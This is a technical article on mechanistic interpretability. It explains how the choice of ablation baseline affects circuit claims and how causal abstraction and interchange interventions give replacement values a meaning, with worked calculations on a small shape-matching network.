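# Interchange interventions and causal abstraction as a theory of ablation baselines

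## Circuits, ablations and the values put in place of activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by trying to recover, from the numbers inside it, an algorithm that a person can follow. One of their main tools is ablation, in which they overwrite some of those numbers while the network runs and observe what happens to the output. The replacement value, or baseline, can be zero, an average, a value from another run or something else, and the result often depends on which one the researcher picks.

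### Activations, attention heads and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way from input to output. Activations change with every input, while the network's weights stay the same. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information between token positions: at a given position, a head computes a weighted mixture of material from that position and earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,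 write as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output, and $r^{(0)}$ holds the vectors for the input tokens. Because the contributions add up, the output of any component can influence any later component.

### Circuit claims and how researchers test them

The additive structure lets researchers draw the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the information flowing between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that produces a particular behaviour. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on finding meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Later work on language models mostly uses coarser nodes, such as whole attention heads, although some researchers still use single neurons.

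Anyone who claims to have found a circuit is committed to two things: the components inside it do the job, and the components outside it are not needed. The usual test of the second commitment is to overwrite everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, express the output of a circuit $C$ inside a model $M$, on an input $x$, as

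$$C(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})\big), \quad a \notin C$$

The symbol $do$ comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets $a$ to $\tilde{a}$, whatever the network would have computed. The value $\tilde{a}$ is the baseline. It is part of the definition of $C(x)$, so a circuit's output is undefined until someone chooses a baseline.

Overwriting the components inside the circuit should break the behaviour if it depends on them. A researcher can also start from an altered input on which the network fails, then copy in activations from the original input to see which ones restore the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the first method noising and the second denoising, and warn that the two can identify different components. If the behaviour requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so noising finds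 both, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupt. If either A or B is enough, noising one at a time finds neither, while denoising finds both.

### The indirect object identification task

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John", the indirect object, rather than repeat "Mary", the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and items. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts,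 the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out these steps. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "Mary", signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "Mary". These heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

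To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues had to replace the activations of all the other heads. They rejected zero as an arbitrary value that gave noisy results. Instead, they used average activations over prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name is a duplicate, which the circuit is supposed to detect. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no correct answer because no name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues averaged only within a template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. The replacement activation therefore still reflects the sentence structure and, for a head that outputs names, the fact that it outputs a name, but not which name it is or whether any name is repeated.

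### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit reproduces the full model's performance when everything else is overwritten. Wang and colleagues define it as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average logit difference over IOI prompts, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit. For their circuit the gap was 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56, hence the often-cited figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

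Other studies use other yardsticks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures the divergence between the full model's and the circuit's probability distributions over the next token. Arora and colleagues use a normalised score,

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

where $m$ is a performance metric such as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ stands for the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The baseline enters this formula twice, once through the components outside $C$ and once through the fully ablated model that serves as the zero point of the scale.

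A high score does not prove that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, compensated. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to have similar logit differences after the same components are removed from both. The circuit appeared to pass when components were removed at random, but a search for the worst case found removals that left a gap of as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

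### The common baselines

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) has a notation that covers nearly all the baselines. Let $A(x)$ be the activation of component $A$ on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$. The baselines differ only in the value used for $a$. In the table, $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $X'$ is an input drawn from $D$ independently of $x$, and $\pi$ is a rule for altering an input.

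| Baseline | Value written in place of $A(x)$ | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing further |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | The distribution $D$ |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution | The size of the noise and where it enters |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | The distribution $D$ |
| Counterfactual input | $A(\pi(x))$ | The rule $\pi$ |
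| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(\pi(X'))]$ | The distribution $D$ and the rule $\pi$ |
| Learned constant | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a), M(X))$ | The distribution $D$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ |

In the IOI task, resampling means taking a head's activation from another IOI prompt, whatever its names and template. A counterfactual input keeps the sentence and changes the names, in order to alter one thing and hold the rest constant. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations between these prompts can show where the network processes the landmark, but not where it detects that the text is English or that the sentence is about a location. The three-name average in the original IOI study is a counterfactual mean.

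The term "Gaussian noise" covers more than one procedure. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens at the start of the network, with three times the standard deviation of such vectors, and let everything downstream change as a result. They then reset single activations to their original values to see which of them restored the answer "Seattle". The noise reaches a given component only through the layers before it, whereas the formula in the table adds it to the component directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replaces the head's activation with a draw from a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation in each dimension as the head's usual activations.

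The learned constant is the most recent of the seven. Li and Janson use gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, to search for the single value that least harms the model's predictions across the task. They want such a value because of what they think ablation is for.

The literature uses these terms loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda list activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as names for one technique, copying in activations from a run on a different input. Miller and colleagues likewise use "resample ablation" for what the table lists as a counterfactual input. The distinction between a random draw and a counterfactual input still matters, because a random draw from $D$ carries no information about $x$, while $\pi(x)$ usually shares most of its words with $x$, so its activation may still carry a good deal.

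### Causal models and hard interventions

Writing a value into a running network is an example of a hard intervention on a causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

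A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a procedure for adding three numbers as an example. Besides the input numbers, the model has three variables: $S_1$, the sum of the first two numbers; $w$, the third number; and $S_2 = S_1 + w$, the output. On the input [1, 3, 5], the model gives $S_1 = 4$, $w = 5$ and $S_2 = 9$. An intervention that sets $S_1$ to 9 changes the output to 14, because the mechanism for $S_2$ still adds $S_1$ and $w$. The 9 is the value that $S_1$ takes on another input, [4, 5, 6].

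A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are activations, its mechanisms are the computations that produce them, and writing a fixed value into an activation is a hard intervention. The definition allows any value in a variable's range, so it gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. This causes no difficulty in the addition model, where setting $S_1$ to 0 clearly means that the first two numbers add up to zero. But replacing an attention head's output with a vector of zeros, or with the average of a hundred vectors, has no such obvious meaning.

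### Whether the claim settles the baseline

Researchers have not converged on an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on method and showed that different choices could lead to different conclusions about the same network. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Recent work is just as varied:

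- *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* resamples the edges outside the circuit.
- Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set components to zero, note that zero is arbitrary, and repeat the main experiments with means.
- *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the dependence on the replacement distribution as a quantity to measure, and does not assume that one circuit exists independently of it.

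According to Miller and colleagues, the claim that a certain set of heads performs the IOI task is incomplete until it specifies an ablation baseline. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On their account, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should ablate with zeros, while one who takes that behavior as given and asks only how the model selects the right name should ablate with means.

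Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, suggests a different answer for claims that do more than list heads. If the claim also names an algorithm and specifies which activations carry which of its variables, a replacement value has a meaning in that algorithm, as the 9 did in the addition example.

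## How causal abstraction gives a replacement value a meaning

To interpret a vector of activations as a number, like the 9 in the addition example, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to values of $S_1$, the sum of the first two numbers. In causal abstraction, this mapping is part of the hypothesis, which holds only if corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm give the same result.

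### The alignment

Geiger and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model, which is the network with its activations as variables, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, the hypothesised algorithm. An alignment $\langle \Pi, \pi \rangle$ connects the two:

- $\Pi$ (capital pi) is a partition. It sorts the network's activations into cells that do not overlap. Each high-level variable $X$ has one non-empty cell, $\Pi_X$, and the activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover cell, $\Pi_\bot$.
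- $\pi$ (small pi) is a family of maps, one for each high-level variable. The map $\pi_X$ takes a setting of all the activations in $\Pi_X$ and returns a value of $X$. Every value of $X$ must come from at least one setting, but the map may be partial, meaning that some settings have no value at all.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is True if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. The obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second does. The output $Z$ is whether $Y_1$ equals $Y_2$. They built a small network by hand to run this algorithm. Four neurons in its first hidden layer form the cell for $Y_1$, the other four form the cell for $Y_2$, and the deeper hidden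 neurons go into $\Pi_\bot$.

Once the cell maps are in place, two further functions follow from them. The function $\tau$ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm:

$$\tau(v) = \bigcup_{X} \pi_X\big(\mathrm{Proj}_{\Pi_X}(v)\big)$$

Here $v$ lists a value for every activation, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\Pi_X}(v)$ is the part of that list in the cell $\Pi_X$. For each high-level variable, the formula translates the activations in its cell, then collects the results. The function $\omega$ translates interventions. Given an intervention that fixes whole cells, it returns the high-level intervention that fixes the matching variables to the translated values. It is undefined for an intervention that fixes only part of a cell or fixes any activation in $\Pi_\bot$.

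### The commuting condition

The test of the hypothesis is a single equation:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

$I$ is an intervention on the network. It includes the choice of input, since feeding in an input sets the input variables. $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the network under that intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ returns the values that satisfy all the mechanisms at once. For a network without loops, these are the activations of one run. On the right, $\omega(I)$ is the translated intervention and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}$ is the algorithm under that translated intervention. The equation means that if you intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state, you get the state that the algorithm reaches under the translated intervention.

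If this equation holds for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ under the alignment. Geiger and colleagues count the equation as false if the left-hand side is undefined because the network ends in a state for which $\tau$ has no value.

The algorithm can be far simpler than the network and still be a causal abstraction of it, as long as it preserves the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish.

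### Why the translation of interventions cannot be a free choice

The equation has a predecessor, which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". It let the researcher choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this was too permissive, because a convenient choice of $\omega$ could hide real differences between two models. Their remedy was to derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule: a low-level intervention $V = v$ corresponds to a high-level intervention $C = c$ if

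$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Rst}(V, v)\big) = \mathrm{Rst}(C, c)$$

where $\mathrm{Rst}(V, v)$ is the set of all complete states in which $V$ has the value $v$. Translate every low-level state that is compatible with the intervention. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention, that is the translation. Otherwise the intervention has none.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election in which 99 people vote on a proposition, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, but fixing only the third voter's vote to yes leaves that group's total anywhere between 1 and 33, so this intervention matches no intervention on the total. The same problem arises in circuits when several attention heads jointly carry one variable. Overwriting just one of those heads, like fixing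 one vote, has no high-level counterpart, even if the replacement activation comes from a well-chosen input.

Beckers and Halpern then defined stricter notions. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the high-level model must have a low-level counterpart. A constructive abstraction must also have the partition into cells. They expected the constructive version to be the most useful in practice, and later work on neural networks adopted it.

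The range of permitted interventions matters as much as the translation. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that with fewer permitted interventions, the equation has to hold in fewer cases and constrains the relationship between the two models less. In one of its examples, a high-level model still meets the 2017 condition after losing one of its causal links. Any rule that narrows the permitted replacement values also reduces the number of permitted interventions, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

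### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, brought constructive abstraction to neural networks together with a practical way of testing it. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input while holding some variables at the values they take on other inputs, the source inputs. The later and more general definition is

$$\mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{M}, \langle s_1, \dots, s_k \rangle, \langle X_1, \dots, X_k \rangle\big) = \bigcup_{1 \le j \le k} \mathrm{Proj}_{X_j}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_{s_j})\big)$$

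where $\mathcal{M}$ is any causal model with inputs and outputs, each $s_j$ is a source input, and the $X_j$ are sets of variables that do not overlap. In words: run the model on each source $s_j$, read off the values of $X_j$, and combine them into one hard intervention, which the experimenter then imposes on the base run. The definition applies equally to the network and to the algorithm, so the same pair of inputs yields a matching pair of interventions.

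The 2021 paper uses a network $N_+$ that adds three single digits. The hypothesis is that a location $L_1$ in the network carries $S_1$, the sum of the first two. For a base input $a$ and a source input $a'$, the test is whether

$$C_+^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N_+^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The left side is the output of the algorithm $C_+$ on $a$ when $S_1$ has the value it takes on $a'$. The right side is the output of the network on $a$ when $L_1$ holds the activation it has on $a'$. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network must also give 12. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs. If all of them pass, and a similar test succeeds for the third number, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

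The experiment distinguishes information that affects the output from information that is merely present at a location. In a densely connected network, the activation at $L_1$ may well vary with the third digit, and a classifier trained on that activation might recover the digit. But if the swap always gives 12, regardless of the source's 6, then the information about the third digit at $L_1$ does not affect the output.

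Passing the test shows that each of the 19 values of $S_1$, from 0 to 18, has a counterpart at $L_1$. It doesn't provide an interpretation for the infinitely many other vectors possible at $L_1$.

### Which activations have a meaning

Geiger and colleagues address this directly in their later paper. A researcher who plans an interchange analysis does not have to write out $\pi$ for the intermediate variables. It is enough to supply the partition, the translation of the inputs, and the two models. The rest follows by a construction. Take an activation $z$ in the cell for an intermediate variable $Y$. If some network input $x_L$ produces $z$, translate that input into the corresponding high-level input $x_H$, run the algorithm on it, and read off $Y$:

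$$\pi_Y(z) = \mathrm{Proj}_Y\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{x_H})\big)$$

An activation's meaning is the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the input that produced it. If no input produces $z$, then $\pi_Y(z)$ has no value and $z$ has no meaning.

The hierarchical equality network shows how sparse the resulting map can be. The neurons in each cell hold the positive and negative parts of the difference between the codes of two shapes. Of the nine ordered pairs of shapes, the three matching pairs leave the cell at zero, and the other six each produce a different vector. So $\pi_{Y_1}$ is defined at only seven points of a four-dimensional space, True at zero and False at the other six. $\omega$ covers correspondingly few interventions. Besides the 81 plain inputs, there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for swaps at a given cell, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations for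 swaps at both cells with separate sources. Geiger and colleagues confirmed with code that the commuting condition holds for the network they built.

The construction fails if two inputs produce the same activation $z$ but the algorithm gives $Y$ a different value on each, because $z$ would then need two meanings. Geiger and colleagues take this to refute the hypothesis under that alignment. That seems right, because a cell whose activation is the same whether or not two shapes match cannot be where the network records that they match.

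### The argument for taking baselines from source inputs

These definitions lead to an argument about ablation baselines. Geiger and colleagues state its conclusion, that interchange interventions are the only interventions on intermediate cells that this alignment can translate, but they do not lay out the argument premise by premise.

1. A circuit claim is a claim that a particular algorithm abstracts the network under a particular alignment.
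2. An intervention on the network tests that claim only if it corresponds to an intervention on the algorithm.
3. The claim fixes this correspondence only for realised values, the activations that the network produces on some input.

If this is true, a researcher testing a circuit claim should take the replacement activation from a source input. Replacing it with zero, an average or a noisy vector may produce a striking change in the output, but no prediction about that change follows from the algorithm.

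Some circuit claims assert an abstraction. The account of the IOI circuit describes three steps and assigns heads to each, so it is close to an algorithm with an alignment, although a researcher would still have to state the variables and their possible values. A list of heads sufficient for a task is a different kind of claim, and the argument does not apply to it. Geiger and colleagues fit ablation studies of that kind into their theory with a much simpler high-level model, in which a binary variable records whether the ablation has taken place.

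**Must a test correspond to a high-level intervention?** The commuting condition covers only the interventions for which $\omega$ has a value. For other interventions, there is no predicted state to compare with the observed one, so no result could count for or against the algorithm. The condition therefore does not cover the standard faithfulness test, which overwrites everything outside the circuit. Those components sit in $\Pi_\bot$, where $\omega$ has no value whatever the baseline. A constructive abstraction also does not imply that these components are dispensable. The algorithm omits them, but they still run in the network and may relay information from one cell to another.

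A researcher can claim that a component is idle by giving it its own variable in the algorithm, one that has no influence on the output. Swapping the component's value should then leave the output unchanged. The Stanford AI Lab post treats a spare neuron in its addition network similarly. If no interchange at that neuron ever changes the answer, the neuron plays no causal role in the behaviour.

The premise most open to challenge is that the claim fixes a meaning only for realised values, because it depends on allowing the maps $\pi$ to be partial. Beckers and Halpern required each $\pi$ to be total, as Geiger and colleagues mention in a footnote. A total map gives every vector a high-level value, including zero and the mean, and the commuting condition must hold for all of them, so realised values have no special status.

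The best reason for partial maps is that a circuit claim covers only the states that inputs produce. A researcher who claims that certain neurons carry $Y_1$ means that, on each input, they carry the value of $Y_1$ for that input. Even the meanings of these realised values are assigned "by stipulation", as Geiger and colleagues put it, and the abstraction holds only if the stipulation agrees with how the network behaves. But the claim itself supplies this stipulation, so the researcher has nothing further to decide.

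We can also stipulate meanings for other vectors. For example, we could count any vector in the cell for $Y_1$ as True if it lies closer to the activations for matching pairs than to those for non-matching pairs. This rule makes zero, noise and averages usable as replacement values, but it also becomes part of the hypothesis. If the network then gives the wrong output under a noisy vector, the distance rule may be wrong and the original claim correct.

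The problem is worse if the researcher chooses the meaning after seeing the result. Suppose that the variable and the output each have two values and that changing the variable changes the output. With a single base input, one of the variable's values will always match the network's output, so the test cannot fail. Using many base inputs makes the test somewhat stronger, because a single value must then account for all the outputs. But the test still shows how the network treats a vector that never occurs in it. Beckers and Halpern objected to this kind of freedom in choosing $\omega$.

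Such stipulations have a use in activation steering, where researchers add a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Geiger and colleagues allow $\omega$ to be defined on steering interventions and regard the result as an account of how to control the network, but they deny that it can reveal how the network reasons. Their example is a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. Steering it could have a large effect, but an interchange would have none because it would replace the vector with an identical one.

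The argument therefore requires a replacement value to which $\pi$ assigns a meaning, and zero can qualify. In the hierarchical equality network, a matching pair produces the zero vector, so writing zeros into that cell sets $Y_1$ to True. Nothing guarantees that zero has a meaning for an attention head in a language model. Some activations that a model really produces are also unsuitable. The construction of $\pi$ runs the algorithm on a translated source input, so the source has to be an input that the algorithm covers. GPT-2 produces activations on a passage about the weather, for example, but an algorithm for finding the unrepeated name gives them no value. Among the inputs the algorithm does cover, some are far more informative sources than others.

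### Interchange abstraction

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, name the weaker condition and define it separately. They work in category theory and describe an abstraction as a consistent matching between queries about the two models. In a constructive abstraction, the queries set chosen variables to arbitrary values, whereas in what they call an interchange abstraction, the queries set those variables to values they take on other inputs. The two models must agree for every collection of non-overlapping groups of variables, with a separate source input for each group. They introduce interchange abstraction because in practice a researcher may be able to check only the states that the network generates.

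They also show that an interchange abstraction is a constructive abstraction restricted to settings of the cells obtainable by running the network on source inputs and copying the activations. Each cell's activations occur on some source input, but the cells for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ may come from different sources, so the network may never produce the combination without intervention.

Their version of $\omega$ also explains why the method is practical, since it translates the source input instead of the activation. To find the high-level counterpart of a swap, one runs the algorithm on the translated source and copies the variable's value from that run, without decoding the activation vector. The 2021 experiment on the addition network already worked this way.

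The restriction leaves out states that no swap can reach. For example, two neurons in a cell might agree on every input, and the network might behave erratically as soon as an experimenter made them disagree. The interchange abstraction could still hold, even if no total map satisfied the constructive condition. Researchers can ignore these states with little loss if they only want to know how the network computes its answers on the inputs it receives. If they intend to steer the network into such states, they need the stronger condition, or at least evidence about those states.

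### Interchange intervention accuracy and what it leaves unchecked

Real networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition without exception, so researchers report how often they come close. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big]$$

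$P$ is a probability distribution over the interventions that $\omega$ covers, $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{Out}}$ keeps only the output variables, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the source is always the same as the base, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm's answers. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA.

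IIA is an average, so it depends on $P$ and can hide a systematic failure. In the addition task, only 10 of the 1,000 inputs have two zeros as their first two digits. If bases and sources were drawn uniformly, a network that failed on every swap from those sources would still score 99%, even though one value of $S_1$ never worked. Geiger and colleagues contrast such averages with the measure in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions and would therefore reflect the full size of the failure.

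IIA also compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition covers every aligned variable. This difference doesn't matter in the hierarchical equality network. Swapping the cell for $Y_1$ sets it to the source's activation, and the cell for $Y_2$ keeps the base's activation because it is in the same layer, so only the output remains to be compared.

IIA can be 100% while the commuting condition is false if one intermediate variable depends on another. Suppose a researcher adds a variable to the algorithm that records whether $S_1$ is odd or even and has no effect on the output. The researcher aligns it with idle neurons that compute this directly from the input digits, then runs the network on the base (1, 2, 3), where $S_1$ is 3, and swaps in $L_1$ from the source (4, 4, 6), where $S_1$ is 8. The network outputs 11, as the algorithm requires. But the new variable switches from odd to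 even in the algorithm, while the idle neurons still encode odd because they don't depend on $L_1$, so the commuting condition is false.

Checking the intermediate variables as well would catch the error, but $\pi$ is defined only for activations that some input produces. After a swap, a later cell receives a mixture of signals from the base and the source, and its activation may be one that no single input produces. By Geiger and colleagues' convention, the equation then fails, even if the activation differs from a realised one only in the last decimal place. To make the comparison, a researcher would have to extend $\pi$ to nearby vectors, which brings back the stipulations that source inputs were meant to avoid. Comparing outputs needs no such extension, because the meaning of an output, such as the name with the highest score, is defined in advance for any final activations.

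## One small network under six replacement values

The hierarchical equality network checks whether two pairs of shapes both match or both fail to match. It is small enough that anyone can calculate exactly how each baseline affects it. The accuracies below are new calculations from Geiger and colleagues' published weights and shape codes, because they did not compare baselines on this network.

### How the network reaches its answer

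Each shape enters the network as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square and (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle. Call the four shapes of an input $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first four hidden units, which form the cell for $Y_1$, hold

$$h = \big(\max(a-b,\,0),\ \max(b-a,\,0)\big)$$

with the maximum taken separately for each of the two coordinates. At most one unit per coordinate is above zero. The sum of the four units, $s$, is the distance $|a-b|$, meaning the absolute differences in the two coordinates added together. It is 0 for a matching pair, 1.304 for a pentagon and a triangle, 1.581 for a pentagon and a square, and 1.617 for a square and a triangle. The other four units do the same for $c$ and $d$, and their sum is $t$.

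The rest of the network uses only these two sums. Its first output is

$$o = \max(s-t,0) + \max(t-s,0) - (1-\varepsilon)\big[\max(s,0) + \max(t,0)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that accompanies the paper, sets it to 0.000001. On ordinary inputs neither sum is negative, so the formula reduces to $|s-t| - (1-\varepsilon)(s+t)$, which leaves three cases:

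- If both pairs match, $o$ is exactly 0.
- If only one pair matches, $o$ is $\varepsilon$ times the other pair's distance, a positive number of about a millionth.
- If neither pair matches, $o$ is roughly minus twice the smaller distance, which puts it between −3.23 and −2.61.

A positive output therefore has to mean False. The paper labels this output $O_{\mathsf{True}}$, which would reverse the answers, but the notebook assigns it to the class False. The competing output is only a bias of $10^{-14}$, which the notebook adds so that a tie counts as True. The calculations here follow the notebook, so a positive $o$ means False and a zero or negative $o$ means True.

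Of the 81 inputs, both pairs match in 9, neither matches in 36, and exactly one matches in 36. The right answer is therefore True for 45 inputs and False for 36, and the network gets all 81 right.

### Six baselines and their accuracies

The algorithm's output is whether $Y_1$ equals $Y_2$. If an experimenter replaces $Y_1$ with some value $\tilde{Y}_1$ and leaves $Y_2$ alone, the answer stays right when $\tilde{Y}_1$ happens to be the true value and becomes wrong otherwise. So the algorithm predicts

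$$\text{accuracy} = P(\tilde{Y}_1 = Y_1)$$

The first pair matches in 27 of the 81 inputs, and this count is enough to make the prediction. The table shows the results of overwriting the first cell's four units on every input.

| Replacement for the four units | Value of $Y_1$ it stands for | Share of answers still right |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | True | 1/3 |
| Mean over the 81 inputs | None, unless someone extends $\pi$ | 2/3 |
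| Activation from an independently drawn input | The value on that input | 5/9 |
| Activation from a source with the opposite value | The opposite of the true value | 0 |
| Activation from a source with the same value | The true value | 1 |
| Best constant | False | 2/3 |

**Zero.** Writing zeros makes $s = 0$, as if the first pair always matched. The output is then $\varepsilon t$, so the network answers True exactly when the second pair matches. This is right for the 27 inputs whose first pair matches and wrong for the other 54.

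**Independent resampling.** The answer stays correct if the first pairs of the base and the source both match (27 × 27 = 729 combinations) or if neither does (54 × 54 = 2,916). Together these are 3,645 of the 6,561 combinations, or 5/9. This figure averages over swaps that leave $Y_1$ unchanged, which all preserve the answer, and swaps that flip it, which all make the answer wrong.

**Sources chosen by their value.** Geiger and colleagues illustrate a swap with the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Only one pair matches in each, so the answer to both is False. Copying the source's first cell into the base run gives $s = 1.581$ and $t = 1.617$. The output is −3.16, which means True, the algorithm's answer when neither pair matches. Every swap that flips $Y_1$ changes the answer, so accuracy at the original task is 0. Interchange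 intervention accuracy is 100%, because the network's answer matches the algorithm's on every swap. A source with the same value of $Y_1$ but different shapes can change $s$, for example from 1.304 to 1.617, but never alters the answer.

The **best constant** here is the one that preserves the most right answers, whereas Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises a loss. With any constant in the cell, the output can depend only on the second pair. When the second pair matches, the right answer is False for 18 inputs and True for 9. When it doesn't match, the right answer is True for 36 inputs and False for 18. So no constant can preserve more than 18 + 36 = 54 of the 81 answers, or 2/3. The activation of any non-matching pair reaches this limit, so the best constant can be a realised value that stands for $Y_1$ = False.

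### The mean needs an extra assumption

The mean activation is about (0.332, 0.168, 0.332, 0.168), which sums to 1.00. No input produces this activation, because at least one of the first and third units is zero in every real run, while the mean has 0.332 in both. No pair of shapes has a sum of 1.00 either.

The network nevertheless handles this vector much as it handles a non-matching pair. The output is slightly positive, meaning False, if the second pair matches, and about −2.00, meaning True, if it doesn't. The algorithm gives the same answers with $Y_1$ fixed at False, and they are right for the 54 inputs whose first pair doesn't match. The accuracy of 2/3 follows from the algorithm only if we extend $\pi$ to map the mean to False. The output of −2.00 is also outside the range that ordinary runs produce for two non-matching pairs, which a finer measure than accuracy would detect.

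Extending $\pi$ by distance, as considered earlier for vectors without a meaning, gives contradictory results here. In Euclidean distance, the mean is 0.53 from the zero vector, which is the activation for all matching pairs, and 0.69 from the nearest activation for a non-matching pair. A nearest-neighbour rule therefore maps the mean to True and predicts an accuracy of 1/3. A rule that compares distances to each group's average maps it to False, because it is only 0.26 from the non-matching average, and predicts 2/3. Both rules classify all seven realised activations correctly. The network's accuracy matches the second prediction, but the original hypothesis gives no reason to prefer that rule.

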